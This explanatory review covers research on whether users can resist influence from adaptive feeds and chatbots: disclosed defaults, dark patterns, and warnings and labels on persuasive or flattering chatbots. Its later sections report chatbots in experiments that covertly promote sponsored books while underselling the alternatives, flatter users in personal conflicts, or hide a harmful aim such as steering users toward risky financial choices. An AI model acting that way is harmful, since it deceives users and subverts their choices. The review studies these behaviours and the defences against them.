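# Can users resist preference-shaping by adaptive AI systems, and does resistance work?

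## What preference-shaping is, and what it means for resistance to work

Adaptive systems, such as social media feeds, online shops and AI assistants, change what they show or say in response to a user's behaviour. A feed shows more of whatever a person lingers on, and an assistant may carry details from one conversation into the next. What people see also affects what they choose, and over time it may affect what they believe and want. Preference-shaping happens when a system's outputs change what a person wants, values or believes, whether or not anyone intended the change. Resistance is anything a user does to reduce a system's influence, from ignoring a sponsored suggestion to wiping an assistant's memory. It is hard to establish whether resistance works, partly because "works" can mean several things.

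### The loop

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe how one of China's largest short-video apps chooses what to show each user. The system holds an "embedding" for each user, a long list of numbers that represents their tastes, as inferred from past behaviour. It uses the embedding to predict how long the user would watch each candidate video and whether they would like or share it. It then combines these predictions into a score, weighted to suit the platform's business goals, and sends the ten to twenty top-scoring videos to the user's phone. A typical user gets about 400 videos a day and watches about 120 of them for five seconds or more.

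Suppose a viewer who has never followed celebrities is shown a clip of a singer and watches it to the end. The system treats this as a signal and shifts the embedding a little. The next batch has more celebrity clips and, because places are limited, fewer of something else. After some weeks, the viewer knows the celebrities' names, has opinions about them and looks out for news. The viewer now watches such clips for longer, and the system records this as evidence of a taste that its own earlier choices helped produce.

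Luo and colleagues traced much of this loop in a randomised experiment. In spring 2022 the platform had twenty-eight celebrities record short videos telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. The campaign was meant to cut late-night use. For a random tenth of users, the platform added a small bonus to these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m., until one had appeared in the user's feed. In a sample of 200,000 users, late-night use in the group with the bonus rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, total use rose by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the bonus ended. The researchers think the feed had been showing some people less celebrity material than they would happily watch, and so had little data on how they would respond to it. Responses to the reminders supplied that data, and later feeds included more related videos.

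This evidence does not show that the system changed users' tastes. By the researchers' own account, the appetite for celebrities already existed and the system found it, so the feed and users' behaviour could have changed while their tastes stayed the same. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) makes the same distinction about its measurements of drift over repeated rounds of recommendation, which track the system's representation of a user's tastes. That representation can change while the user's own preferences do not. The loop also need not reinforce itself. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) points to evidence that people quickly get bored with very similar content, which works against reinforcement.

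An AI assistant and its user can influence each other in a loop without the assistant being retrained. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) gave one group of participants a chatbot whose instructions included a running summary of their earlier conversations. What a person said in one conversation could affect the advice they got in the next, and that advice could affect what they said later.

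Persuasion, nudges and personalisation are methods that may or may not result in preference-shaping. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines persuasion as any influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour, and manipulation as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. A nudge is a feature of how options are presented, such as a default or an order, that steers choice without removing options. Personalisation means fitting outputs to one user based on data about that user. The sleep campaign used all three. The celebrity's plea was persuasion, the score bonus worked as a nudge because it moved a clip up the order but left the viewer free to swipe past, and the feed around the clip was personalised. A user can resist one method without resisting the others. For example, someone who swipes past every plea still gets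 a feed ordered by their past behaviour.

Users try to resist at several points in the feedback loop. They can look for nudges and sponsored recommendations, or heed a warning that a chatbot may persuade or flatter them. They can press feedback buttons such as "Not interested", or strategically watch or skip things to change what the algorithm shows later. They can also switch personalisation off, or tell an assistant how to answer or what to forget.

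### Four things that studies measure

Tests of these strategies measure at least four outcomes, which are easy to confuse. Exposure is what the system shows the person. Choice is what the person then does, such as watching, buying, sharing or following the advice. Later attitudes or preferences are what the person believes or wants afterwards, including away from the screen. The fourth outcome is whether the person reports feeling in control or feeling influenced.

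In an experiment in India, the first three changed by different amounts. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, worked with a TikTok-like platform that replaced its personalised ranking with randomly picked posts for two million users, while six million others kept the usual feed. Over a month, the users with random feeds saw 27% fewer "toxic" posts, defined here as political posts attacking India's Muslim minority. They shared only 20% fewer, because they were more likely to pass on the toxic posts they did see. In a follow-up survey, their political attitudes did not differ detectably from those of the comparison group, and the survey was precise enough to rule out a shift of even five percentage points.

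The effect probably shrank at each step partly because people with a settled taste for something look for it elsewhere when a feed stops delivering it. Kalra found that the most affected users spent more time on other apps, which the experiment did not change. Attitudes also have sources outside the feed, such as family, work and the news, and a month may be too short to change attitudes formed over years.

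Attitudes are also hard to measure because they change even without an AI system's influence. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a paper on studying people's use of AI over long periods, points out that goals shift over months with age, personality and circumstances. To attribute any of the change to the system, a study needs to compare the system's users with similar people who did not use it, or who used a different version.

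The fourth outcome, how people feel about the influence, can diverge completely from the others. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 Americans with some investing experience to rank three anonymised drug companies as long-term investments. Each participant then talked to a chatbot that argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, and ranked the companies again. The companies were comparably good investments, so there was no right answer. For half the participants, the chatbot tied its arguments to facts about their lives, such as occupation, income, household and values. The evidence and the rest of the procedure stayed the same. Among people who got the ordinary arguments, 35.0% changed their ranking, compared with 59.2% of those who got the tailored arguments, who also moved further towards the chatbot's assigned ranking.

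Tailoring had no detectable effect on participants' ratings of the chatbot's trustworthiness, intelligence, likeability or correctness, so a study that asked only about trust would have found no effect. Participants who got tailored arguments could tell, and they reported feeling more influenced (5.20 on a seven-point scale, against 4.46), but they still moved towards the chatbot's ranking. People whose first ranking was furthest from the chatbot's moved the most towards it, partly because they had more room to move. They also rated its advice as less right, which suggests that people can doubt advice without resisting it.

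Participants in the same experiment also rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to invest in each company, and tailoring had no detectable effect on those ratings. Two measures of what looks like the same decision therefore gave different results, and neither involved real money. The experiment is good evidence that ratings of a chatbot are a poor guide to its influence, but weaker evidence about what people would do with their savings.

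People can also change their behaviour without reporting it. In the DeepMind study, people whose chatbot remembered earlier sessions did not report opening up more than other participants did, yet the number of personal details in their messages rose faster from day to day. A feeling of control may also be false, as with placebo controls, which are settings that make users feel more satisfied or in control even though they don't work as labelled.

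### The share of influence removed

Comparing defences requires a common measure. The simplest is the share of influence removed:

share removed = 1 − (effect on people who resist ÷ effect on comparable people who do not)

Suppose people rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100, talk to a chatbot that argues against their view, and rate it again. Without a defence, their views move 8 points towards the chatbot's side. With the defence, they move 4, so the share removed is 1 − 4/8, or half. After a second defence, people say they trust the chatbot far less, but their views still move 8 points, so the share removed is 1 − 8/8, or zero. If their views had moved 10 points, the share would have been −25%, meaning the defence had backfired.

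Orchinik and Rand (2026) use essentially this measure to test warnings in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. They divide the effect of a warning by the change in views among people who saw no warning. They ask about trust in AI separately, so readers can see whether a warning changed the chatbot's effect on people's views, their general opinion of AI, or both.

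In their study, the chatbot nearly always argued against the view a participant started with, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, whatever happens in between. Some of the movement "towards the chatbot" may therefore have happened without it. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge that the raw before-and-after change is not a clean estimate of persuasion, although comparing warned and unwarned people does cleanly estimate the warning's effect. In the invented example, suppose that 2 of the 8 points would have appeared with no conversation at all. The real influence was then 6 points without the defence and 2 with it, so the defence removed two thirds of it. A third group that never talks to the chatbot would show how much movement occurs without a conversation.

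A percentage reduction also doesn't show how large the effect was. Cutting an effect from 8 points to 4 and cutting one from 1 point to 0.5 are both 50% reductions, but few people would go to much trouble for the second. When the original effect is that small, chance alone can change the percentage a lot, so it helps to know the reduction in points too. The percentage applies only to the outcome measured. If a button halves the number of clips a user sees on some topic, it has halved exposure, but we don't know what share of the clips' influence on attitudes it removed until someone measures attitudes.

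### Three cautions

Many of the chatbot experiments test a system instructed to persuade, which differs from an assistant that has adapted to a person over months. Rahman and colleagues gave their chatbot a ranking to defend, and Orchinik and Rand told theirs to shift people's views. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok argued a set position on a political issue in conversations that ended automatically after 500 seconds. In such cases, users can be warned about a definite intent to persuade. It may be much harder to specify what to warn them about when an assistant has no assigned position and has simply drifted towards what keeps its user content.

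In the DeepMind trial, which comes closer to ordinary use, 992 people sought relationship advice on five consecutive days. Over the five sessions, participants came to feel closer to the chatbot and rated it as more competent and more useful. These changes were about the same whether the chatbot remembered them, had a profile of them from a questionnaire, or knew nothing about them. Akbulut and colleagues attribute the changes mainly to repeated exposure. If they are right, a user who had switched personalisation off would have changed in much the same way. But the trial had no group without a chatbot, so some of the rise could come from participants getting used to the task and the questions.

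A defence can also block influence that a person would want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which models changing preferences formally, gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. A defence that blocked all influence would also block the help she asked for. It could block accurate information too. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted two months. A warning that halved every kind of persuasion would presumably halve that effect as well. To distinguish discernment from blanket suspicion, a test has to include both accurate and misleading arguments and check that the defence reduces the effect of the misleading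 ones more.

Finally, people who choose to resist differ from people who don't. Before the experiment in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) began, 24% of participants were using X's chronological feed and 76% the algorithmic one, which was the default. Comparing the two groups' opinions would mix up the effect of the feed with whatever had led a minority to change the setting. In the stock-ranking experiment, participants who called themselves experienced investors tended to move less towards the chatbot's ranking than novices did, even without any special defence. If experienced investors were also the ones who switched on some protection, it would look effective even if it did nothing.

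Random assignment deals with this problem, so randomised tests count for more than comparisons of users who selected their own settings. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned people to one feed or the other and analysed the two starting groups separately. The method also has limits. About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, so the comparison somewhat understates the effect of full compliance. The researchers also paid people to use a setting, and someone who chose it for their own reasons may use it differently.

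## Recognising nudges and sponsored recommendations

The simplest way to resist a system's influence is to notice it and correct for it. Suppose a shopper asks a chatbot for a detective novel and it suggests five, one of which a publisher has paid to promote. To choose as they would have without the payment, the shopper has to notice that something is pushing them towards a book and work out which one. They also have to want to correct for the push, which they may not if the book looks good anyway. Then they have to correct by the right amount. A shopper who rejects every sponsored book overcorrects, because the sponsored book will sometimes be the best of the five.

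The defence fails if any of these steps fails, so evidence that people noticed a nudge isn't evidence that they resisted it. The last step is especially hard because nobody can observe what they would have chosen without the nudge. The blog post *Overcoming Bias* quotes a 1994 review by Wilson and Brekke, which found "a wide range of seemingly contradictory effects" in experiments that warned people about biasing information. Warnings eliminated the bias in some studies but not in others.

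### Defaults that people know about

Defaults have had the most testing. Governments and employers use them to raise pension saving and organ donation, and the philosopher Luc Bovens argued that such techniques "work best in the dark". Researchers have tested this by telling people about a default and checking whether it still works. Much of this research is meant to establish whether policymakers can be open about nudges and still use them, so a default that works after disclosure is treated as a success. That result is discouraging for people trying to resist a default, because it means that being told about it did not stop it from working.

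In *Warning: You are about to be nudged*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) asked highly educated volunteers, aged about fifty on average, to fill in a hypothetical advance directive. An advance directive records which treatments a person wants if they become too ill to say. This one covered five treatments, such as resuscitation and feeding tubes. Each participant was randomly given a form with the boxes already ticked either for prolonging life or for comfort. Some learned about the defaults before they started and others only after they had finished.

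Among people who didn't know about the default in advance, 46.9% of answers favoured comfort when comfort was the default and 30.2% when the default was prolonging life, a gap of 16.7 points. Among people who knew, the figures were 50.7% and 41.2%, a gap of 9.5 points. Knowing in advance therefore removed about 43% of the default's influence (1 − 9.5/16.7), but this estimate is rough. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude only that disclosure "may have weakened" the default, and the remaining effect was statistically significant on average across the five treatments but for only one of them individually.

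Everyone then filled in the form again with no boxes ticked. People who had just learned about the default still differed by 11 points depending on which default they had been given. They knew that chance had decided which boxes came ticked, and sticking with their earlier answers no longer saved them any effort. Perhaps the ticked boxes had led them to think of reasons for the default option that they still found convincing once the ticks were gone. If so, noticing a nudge after making a choice helps much less than noticing it beforehand.

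Participants also chose an overall goal on the form, and neither the default nor the disclosure made any difference to that choice. More than three quarters of every group chose comfort. A settled preference seems to have protected people better than the warning did, although Loewenstein and colleagues note that defaults changed overall goals in a study of real advance directives, whose participants were less educated.

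In *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?*, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018) ran a laboratory experiment with a default contribution towards reducing carbon emissions. According to the 2016 working-paper version, the default raised contributions. Telling people its purpose, with or without explaining that it might influence them, did not significantly change how much they gave. The results were inconclusive when people were told only that the default might influence them. The researchers found no evidence that reactance, the urge to push back when one's freedom seems threatened, changed how people responded to disclosure.

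A recent meta-analysis, *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025), points the same way. It pooled 117 comparisons from 23 publications with 15,855 participants. Where the outcome was an actual choice, disclosed nudges worked slightly better than undisclosed ones, by 0.12 standard deviations. This advantage may not be real, because it disappeared when the researchers kept only experiments that included a group with no nudge. Two of their three corrections for publication bias also brought it to about zero, though the third made it larger. Another reason for doubt is that some of the disclosures openly asked people to help the researchers. Still, the pooled results give no sign that disclosure weakens nudges. About 88% of the comparisons concern defaults, however, and only two of the publications describe field experiments.

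*Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) reports that many participants in disclosure experiments never take the disclosure in. In several studies, about half of participants or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about it. In one pair of experiments, about a third of people noticed a preselected option on their own, and nearly 60% noticed it when a message pointed it out. The effect of telling people about a nudge may therefore be much smaller than the effect of their knowing about it, which is a reason not to conclude from these experiments that awareness is useless.

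Suppose that noticing a default halves its effect on a person. If a third of people notice it without a disclosure, the default has about 83% of its full effect on average. If a disclosure raises the share who notice to 60%, the default has 70% of its full effect. An experiment would then find that disclosure reduced the default's average effect by only about 16%, which is easy to miss in a small sample, even though noticing halved the effect for each person who noticed.

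Michaelsen also lists a few cases in which disclosure weakened a nudge. In one, the share of people who donated part of a 50-cent bonus to charity fell from 62% to 50%. In another, people choosing features for an imaginary apartment took fewer luxury extras once they knew about the default, but just as many environmentally friendly ones. This suggests that people correct for a nudge when they object to what it promotes. However, these are a handful of exceptions among dozens of experiments, so they could also be due to chance, and other experiments on charitable giving found no effect of disclosure.

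### Spotting dark patterns

People have more reason to object to dark patterns, which are interfaces designed to trick or pressure users into choices that benefit the company. In *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it* (2021), Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues showed 406 people in the UK ten screens based on real websites and apps, for 10 to 40 seconds each. Nine contained dark patterns, and 59% of participants correctly identified at least five.

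Some patterns were much easier to spot than others. When a hotel page announced that only two rooms were left, 84% of participants recognised the pressure. Only 14% fully identified the problem with a welcome screen that used a single "I agree" button for both its terms of service and its advertising cookies, and another 36% partly identified it. Participants knew they were looking for manipulation, so they would probably spot less of it in everyday use.

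The researchers then explained each pattern and asked people how likely it was to influence them, on a scale from −2 to 2. The hotel message scored 0.39 and the welcome screen 0.36, although far more people had spotted the hotel message. A traveller who recognises a scarcity message still may not know whether the rooms are running out, so hurrying may be sensible. People thought a clothing advert whose "no" button read "No thanks, I like wearing lame clothes" was unlikely to influence them. It scored −0.85, and 71% had spotted it.

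Autoplay, which starts the next episode of a series automatically, scored highest, at 0.72. About half of participants had spotted it. It was the only dark pattern that people on average found acceptable. Someone who likes autoplay may see exactly what it does and not want to correct for it.

Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues conclude that awareness does not equip people to oppose manipulation. *All in one stroke?* (2021), which draws on the same survey, adds that people's general awareness of online influence did not predict how susceptible they thought they were. People who spotted more patterns did rate themselves as less susceptible, but they may be better protected or just more confident. Because participants predicted their own behaviour and were not observed, the survey is stronger evidence about what people can recognise than about what they can resist.

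*From Awareness to Action* (2023) proposes explaining dark patterns to users and also giving them a tool to alter the web pages they visit. If users can remove a countdown or a preselected box, they no longer have to work out how much it is affecting them.

### Believing that other people are more easily swayed

People may also fail to correct for an influence because they believe that persuasion and manipulation sway other people more than themselves. Psychologists call this belief the third-person effect. In their meta-analysis, Bruns and colleagues mention this effect as a reason why people might not resist a nudge even after learning about it.

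The dark-pattern survey found a gap of this kind. Participants rated three statements twice, once about themselves and once about people in general, again on a scale from −2 to 2. They agreed fairly strongly that online designs can influence people (1.30) and slightly less strongly that designs can influence them personally (1.05). The gap was wider for worry. On average, participants were worried about manipulative designs influencing other people (0.60) but not themselves (−0.29). One participant was not worried "because I know myself well enough to question things".

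Part of this gap may be reasonable. Participants could consistently believe that manipulative websites can harm people but not themselves, because the websites need only harm someone for the first belief to be true. A small minority of participants also said they were worried about children, elderly people or others they considered vulnerable. On the question about influence, most people gave themselves and others the same rating, but at least 98 of the 115 who didn't rated other people higher.

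Age differences are harder to explain as good judgement. Older participants were less likely to think that online designs influenced them, yet they spotted fewer dark patterns. After adjusting for education and internet use, the researchers found that people under 24 identified about one more pattern out of nine than people aged 56 and over. One older participant wrote that they found it "relatively easy to avoid being manipulated". Some older people may be right that they are less influenced, because they use fewer online services. But someone who underestimates their own susceptibility has little reason to look for manipulation or correct for it. A survey of beliefs can't show whether the third-person effect makes people correct less.

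### A chatbot with books to sell

Every step is harder with a shopping chatbot, because the system that answers the shopper's questions is also selling to them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose one book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. The sponsored books therefore suited participants no better or worse than the others, and someone choosing at random would pick one about 20% of the time.

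About 400 participants used each of the shop's five versions. The first was an ordinary search page with unlabelled sponsored books at the top. In the second, a chatbot listed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. In the third, the chatbot had instructions to persuade people to take sponsored books and never to reveal this. The fourth had a similar persuasive chatbot, but participants saw a warning that it would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label on those books. In the fifth, the chatbot had instructions to persuade so subtly that nobody would notice.

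The chatbots ran on five leading models of the time: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b. Results did not differ significantly between models. After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations and, if so, towards which books.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Accuracy among those who noticed | Overall detection score |
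|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Subtly persuasive chatbot | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

Accuracy here is the share of the books a person named that were sponsored, averaged across people. In the overall score, anyone who noticed no bias gets a zero.

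Chatting made little difference by itself, but the persuasive chatbot nearly tripled the rate at which people chose sponsored books, from 22.4% with the search page to 61.2%. The warning and labels lowered this only slightly, to 55.5%. They cut the chatbot's increase over the search page from 38.8 to 33.1 percentage points, or by about 15%.

Even that 15% may be due to chance, because the difference of 5.7 points was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Its 95% interval runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so the warning and labels may have removed nearly two fifths of the extra choices or none. The comparison also isn't fully randomised, because the researchers tested the persuasive chatbot in January 2026 and the labelled version in February.

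With the unlabelled persuasive chatbot, 77.7% of participants said they had noticed no bias. Those who did notice could usually tell which books the chatbot was promoting. Even with the warning and labels, about 60% reported no bias. Some of them may have seen the labels but not regarded openly sponsored recommendations as "bias", so more people probably knew that the chatbot was promoting something than reported bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the label but did not apply it to what the chatbot was telling them.

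The figures leave open whether noticing bias helps people resist it. The warning and labels raised the proportion who noticed bias by 17.6 points. By a rough calculation, if all of these additional people had chosen as search users did, the choice of sponsored books would have fallen by about 6.8 points (0.176 × 38.8). It actually fell by 5.7 points. So the warning may have worked well on the few people it reached, or it may have barely worked on anyone. In the stock-ranking experiment by Rahman and colleagues, by contrast, people who got tailored arguments reported feeling more influenced and still moved further towards the chatbot's view.

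The subtle chatbot sold fewer sponsored books because it pushed them less hard, and participants were no better at resisting it. Those who used it noticed bias about as rarely as people using the search page, yet they chose sponsored books nearly twice as often. A company could therefore give up some of its influence to make the rest very hard to detect.

Participants could then keep their book or swap it for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between versions. Next, the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The proportion keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasive versions, by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot, and by 1.2 points with the search page, where the drop was not statistically significant. People who had seen the warning and labels reacted as strongly to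 this explanation as people who hadn't, which suggests that they learned something from it that they hadn't learned from the labels.

Five points is a larger reaction than it sounds, because most people had already taken the dollar. With the unlabelled persuasive chatbot, about 152 people had kept their book, and 26 of them, roughly one in six, now gave it up. Five people switched the other way. Salvi and colleagues interpret the high proportion who stuck with their choice as a sign that the chatbot had created genuine conviction, but the only alternative was a dollar, so someone who now wished they had picked a different book had no way to show it.

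The chatbot's methods help explain why its influence was so hard to correct for. It praised the sponsored books, as a wary shopper might expect, but it also undersold the others. It attached caveats to them or described them flatly and briefly, while sponsored books got 67 more words on average. These two underselling tactics were the strongest predictors of whether someone chose a sponsored book. This is a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation and some shoppers may have prompted more underselling.

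If playing down the alternatives did cause much of the effect, discounting the praise for the labelled book would not have been enough. Shoppers would also have had to imagine what an impartial adviser would have said about the other four. The researchers had asked participants not to search the web for information about the books, but outside the experiment shoppers could look up reviews.

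## Warning people about persuasive and flattering chatbots

Most people who used the persuasive shopping chatbot didn't notice that it was promoting certain books. People who are warned about an influence don't have to detect it themselves, but they still have to resist it. The usual theory is that they do this by arguing back.

According to Friestad and Wright's 1994 persuasion knowledge model, people who recognise an attempt to persuade them treat the message as a move by someone with a goal rather than as neutral advice. Petty and Cacioppo had linked forewarning to resistance in 1977, through the counter-arguments people think up when they know an appeal is coming. Wood and Quinn's two 2003 meta-analyses of forewarning experiments support the idea that a warning can make people scrutinise an appeal and resist it more.

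Suppose a homeowner opposes new flats on her street and learns that a chatbot will try to change her mind. She can prepare her arguments about parking before the chat begins, and when the chatbot cites a study on rents, she may ask who paid for it. The theory suits her case because she has an opinion to defend. It is less clear how she should use a warning that a chatbot will agree with her too readily, because she would have to come up with arguments against her own side.

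### Warnings about persuasion

Orchinik and Rand tested a short warning in two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans. Some participants read that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and can have motives beyond giving accurate information. They also read that people can "prompt" LLMs to persuade or manipulate, and that LLMs may emphasise one side of an issue. A control group saw no warning. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that had been instructed to shift their views.

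In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people talked with Grok 4.5 about one of fifteen political questions, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty. Some of them also learned which side the chatbot would argue for.

Without a warning, views moved about 8.4 points towards the chatbot's side on a 100-point scale. Warnings reduced this movement by 48.1% (95% interval 36.8% to 59.5%). When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the reduction was a modest 2.06 points (95% interval 0.73 to 3.40). This is less than 48.1% of 8.4 points because the chatbots moved people much further on some topics than on others, and the two calculations weight the topics differently.

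The evidence is also stronger for the two experiments together than for the second alone. In the second, the general warning reduced movement by 3.23 points, but the interval ran from a reduction of 6.51 to an increase of 0.04, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). A warning that also told people which side the chatbot would argue reduced movement by 3.50 points, which was just statistically significant. The two warnings did not differ detectably, so people may gain little from knowing which way a chatbot will push, perhaps because its side becomes obvious once it starts arguing.

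Trust in generative AI fell by 0.83 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning protected people against political persuasion without making them distrust AI in general. But the confidence interval extends to a loss of 2.35 points, so trust could have fallen by as much as persuasion did.

### Less change, or less reported change?

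Participants answered the same questions before and after a short conversation. Someone who has just read that chatbots can manipulate people may repeat their first answer to avoid looking gullible. The first experiment included a partial check, in which participants chose which of two housing charities would receive a $100 donation. But Orchinik and Rand averaged this choice with four attitude questions and did not report it separately, so it can't show whether warned participants were less persuaded or only repeated their answers.

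Better evidence comes from what warned people write during the conversation. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant exchanged three messages with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue for the economists' view and stay truthful.

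Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. A stronger version of this warning added facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Altman has given money to both parties, so the researchers could do this truthfully for Democrats and Republicans.

Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a five-step scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw no warning, and by 0.86 points among people who saw the stronger warning. The stronger warning reduced the influence by 28% (interval 16% to 40%), and the milder one reduced it by 23%. The share of participants who changed their minds completely fell from 34.4% to 22.1%.

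People who saw the stronger warning also wrote more and argued more, according to an LLM that compared pairs of transcripts. They did not become more dismissive. This fits the theory well and makes it less likely that warned people simply under-reported how much their views had changed. It doesn't rule that out, since participants can also argue for show.

Neither experiment followed people up or recorded what they did about the issue, and a change in attitude is a poor guide to action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask British adults to sign real petitions. In one of their two experiments, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. But the chatbot versions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures, and the two effects were almost uncorrelated. So a warning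 that halves attitude change may reduce a chatbot's effect on signing by more or less than half, though the study did not test warnings.

### What a warning has to contain

DiGiuseppe and Robison had another group read a more general caution that AI systems may still be biased despite efforts to balance them, and should be treated as helpful tools rather than final authorities. This caution had no detectable effect on persuasion. Orchinik and Rand's general warning did work, and one obvious difference is that it mentioned motives and manipulation as well as mistakes.

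Telling people that they are talking to an AI does even less. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), support for a policy rose by 12.6 points after an ordinary persuasive chat and by 13.1 points when the chat carried an AI label. The researchers could rule out a label effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Few participants overlooked the label, since 97.8% of them remembered it afterwards. Disclosing that the chatbot intended to persuade did reduce persuasion. A warning thus seems to work only if it gives people a reason to suspect the argument, which an AI label no longer does.

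A warning can also give people a bad reason to distrust an argument. The chatbot in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment was truthfully correcting mistakes, so the warning made people more resistant to accurate information. It worked by appealing to party loyalty, which has little to do with whether rent control increases the supply of housing. Orchinik and Rand's chatbots argued about political questions on which both sides have reasonable arguments, and the researchers leave for future work whether their warning would also weaken helpful persuasion.

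### Labels on a flattering chatbot

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with and flatter users even when they are wrong. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that talking to a flattering chatbot about a personal conflict made people less willing to repair it. Some of the same researchers then tested whether a warning label would help, in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026).

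Researchers asked 2,610 people to discuss a real dispute from their own lives, such as one about excluding somebody, with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable. One group saw no banner, and the others saw one of three banners above the chat throughout its eight turns. The first was "This chatbot is AI, not human." The second warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The third added that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

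The basic AI banner had no detectable effect on any measure. The table shows how much the other two labels changed people's answers compared with no label, in standard deviations. An effect of 0.1 is small and would move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 46th or 54th.

| Outcome | Flattery warning | Flattery warning with harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18* | −0.16* |
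| Trust in its performance | −0.11* | −0.11* |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11* | −0.11* |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15* | −0.11* |
| Belief in having been in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 | −0.01 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. Neither label changed how far people felt that the chatbot understood, validated and cared for them.

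Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels change how people see a flattering chatbot but don't reliably reduce its influence, so they may give a false sense of protection. Someone who left a friend out of a holiday might see the label, rate the chatbot as less objective, and still feel no need to apologise. Legislators in California and New York have considered rules that rely on such labels.

The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The labels reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09, and reduced perceived objectivity by only slightly more, 0.11. The researchers had decided in advance that 0.15 was the smallest effect worth caring about. The intervals for belief in being right extend to reductions of 0.19 and 0.20, so a small but useful effect on that belief is still possible. The evidence on repair is firmer for the label that mentioned harms,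 because its interval excludes any improvement larger than 0.09.

Every participant also talked to the flattering version. Without a group that talked to a neutral chatbot, nobody can calculate what share of the flattery's influence the labels removed.

The labels may also have helped by reducing people's future exposure to flattery, since those who saw them said they were less likely to use the chatbot again. The experiment ended after one conversation, so it didn't measure whether they followed through.

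### Flagging tactics during the chat

A more elaborate defence can point to particular sentences, instead of showing the same banner whatever the chatbot says. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested such an interface with 488 people seeking everyday advice. The chatbot had a hidden, harmful aim, such as steering people who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

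About half of the participants saw a notice after the chatbot's third reply warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each suspect reply labelled the pressure it used as emotional, cognitive or social. Users who clicked on the reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted and read the name of the tactic, how it might work on them and what hidden aim it might serve. They could also open a summary of the whole conversation.

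People's beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's aim without the interface and 3.3 points with it, so the interface removed 78% of the influence. The difference is 0.50 standard deviations, somewhat more than the 0.35 to 0.43 that Smith and colleagues cite from Banas and Rains's 2010 meta-analysis of inoculation and forewarning.

This is the largest reduction in any of these experiments, but it depended on information ordinary users would not have. Before each reply, the chatbot planned which tactic to use, and the interface took its flags from that plan. The researchers also tried to detect tactics from the conversation alone. Two human judges agreed with each other at only 0.35 to 0.49, and an LLM agreed with them at 0.01 to 0.11, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A browser extension working only from the conversation would raise false alarms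 and miss real manipulation. Because every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, the results don't show how people would treat good advice that the interface wrongly flagged.

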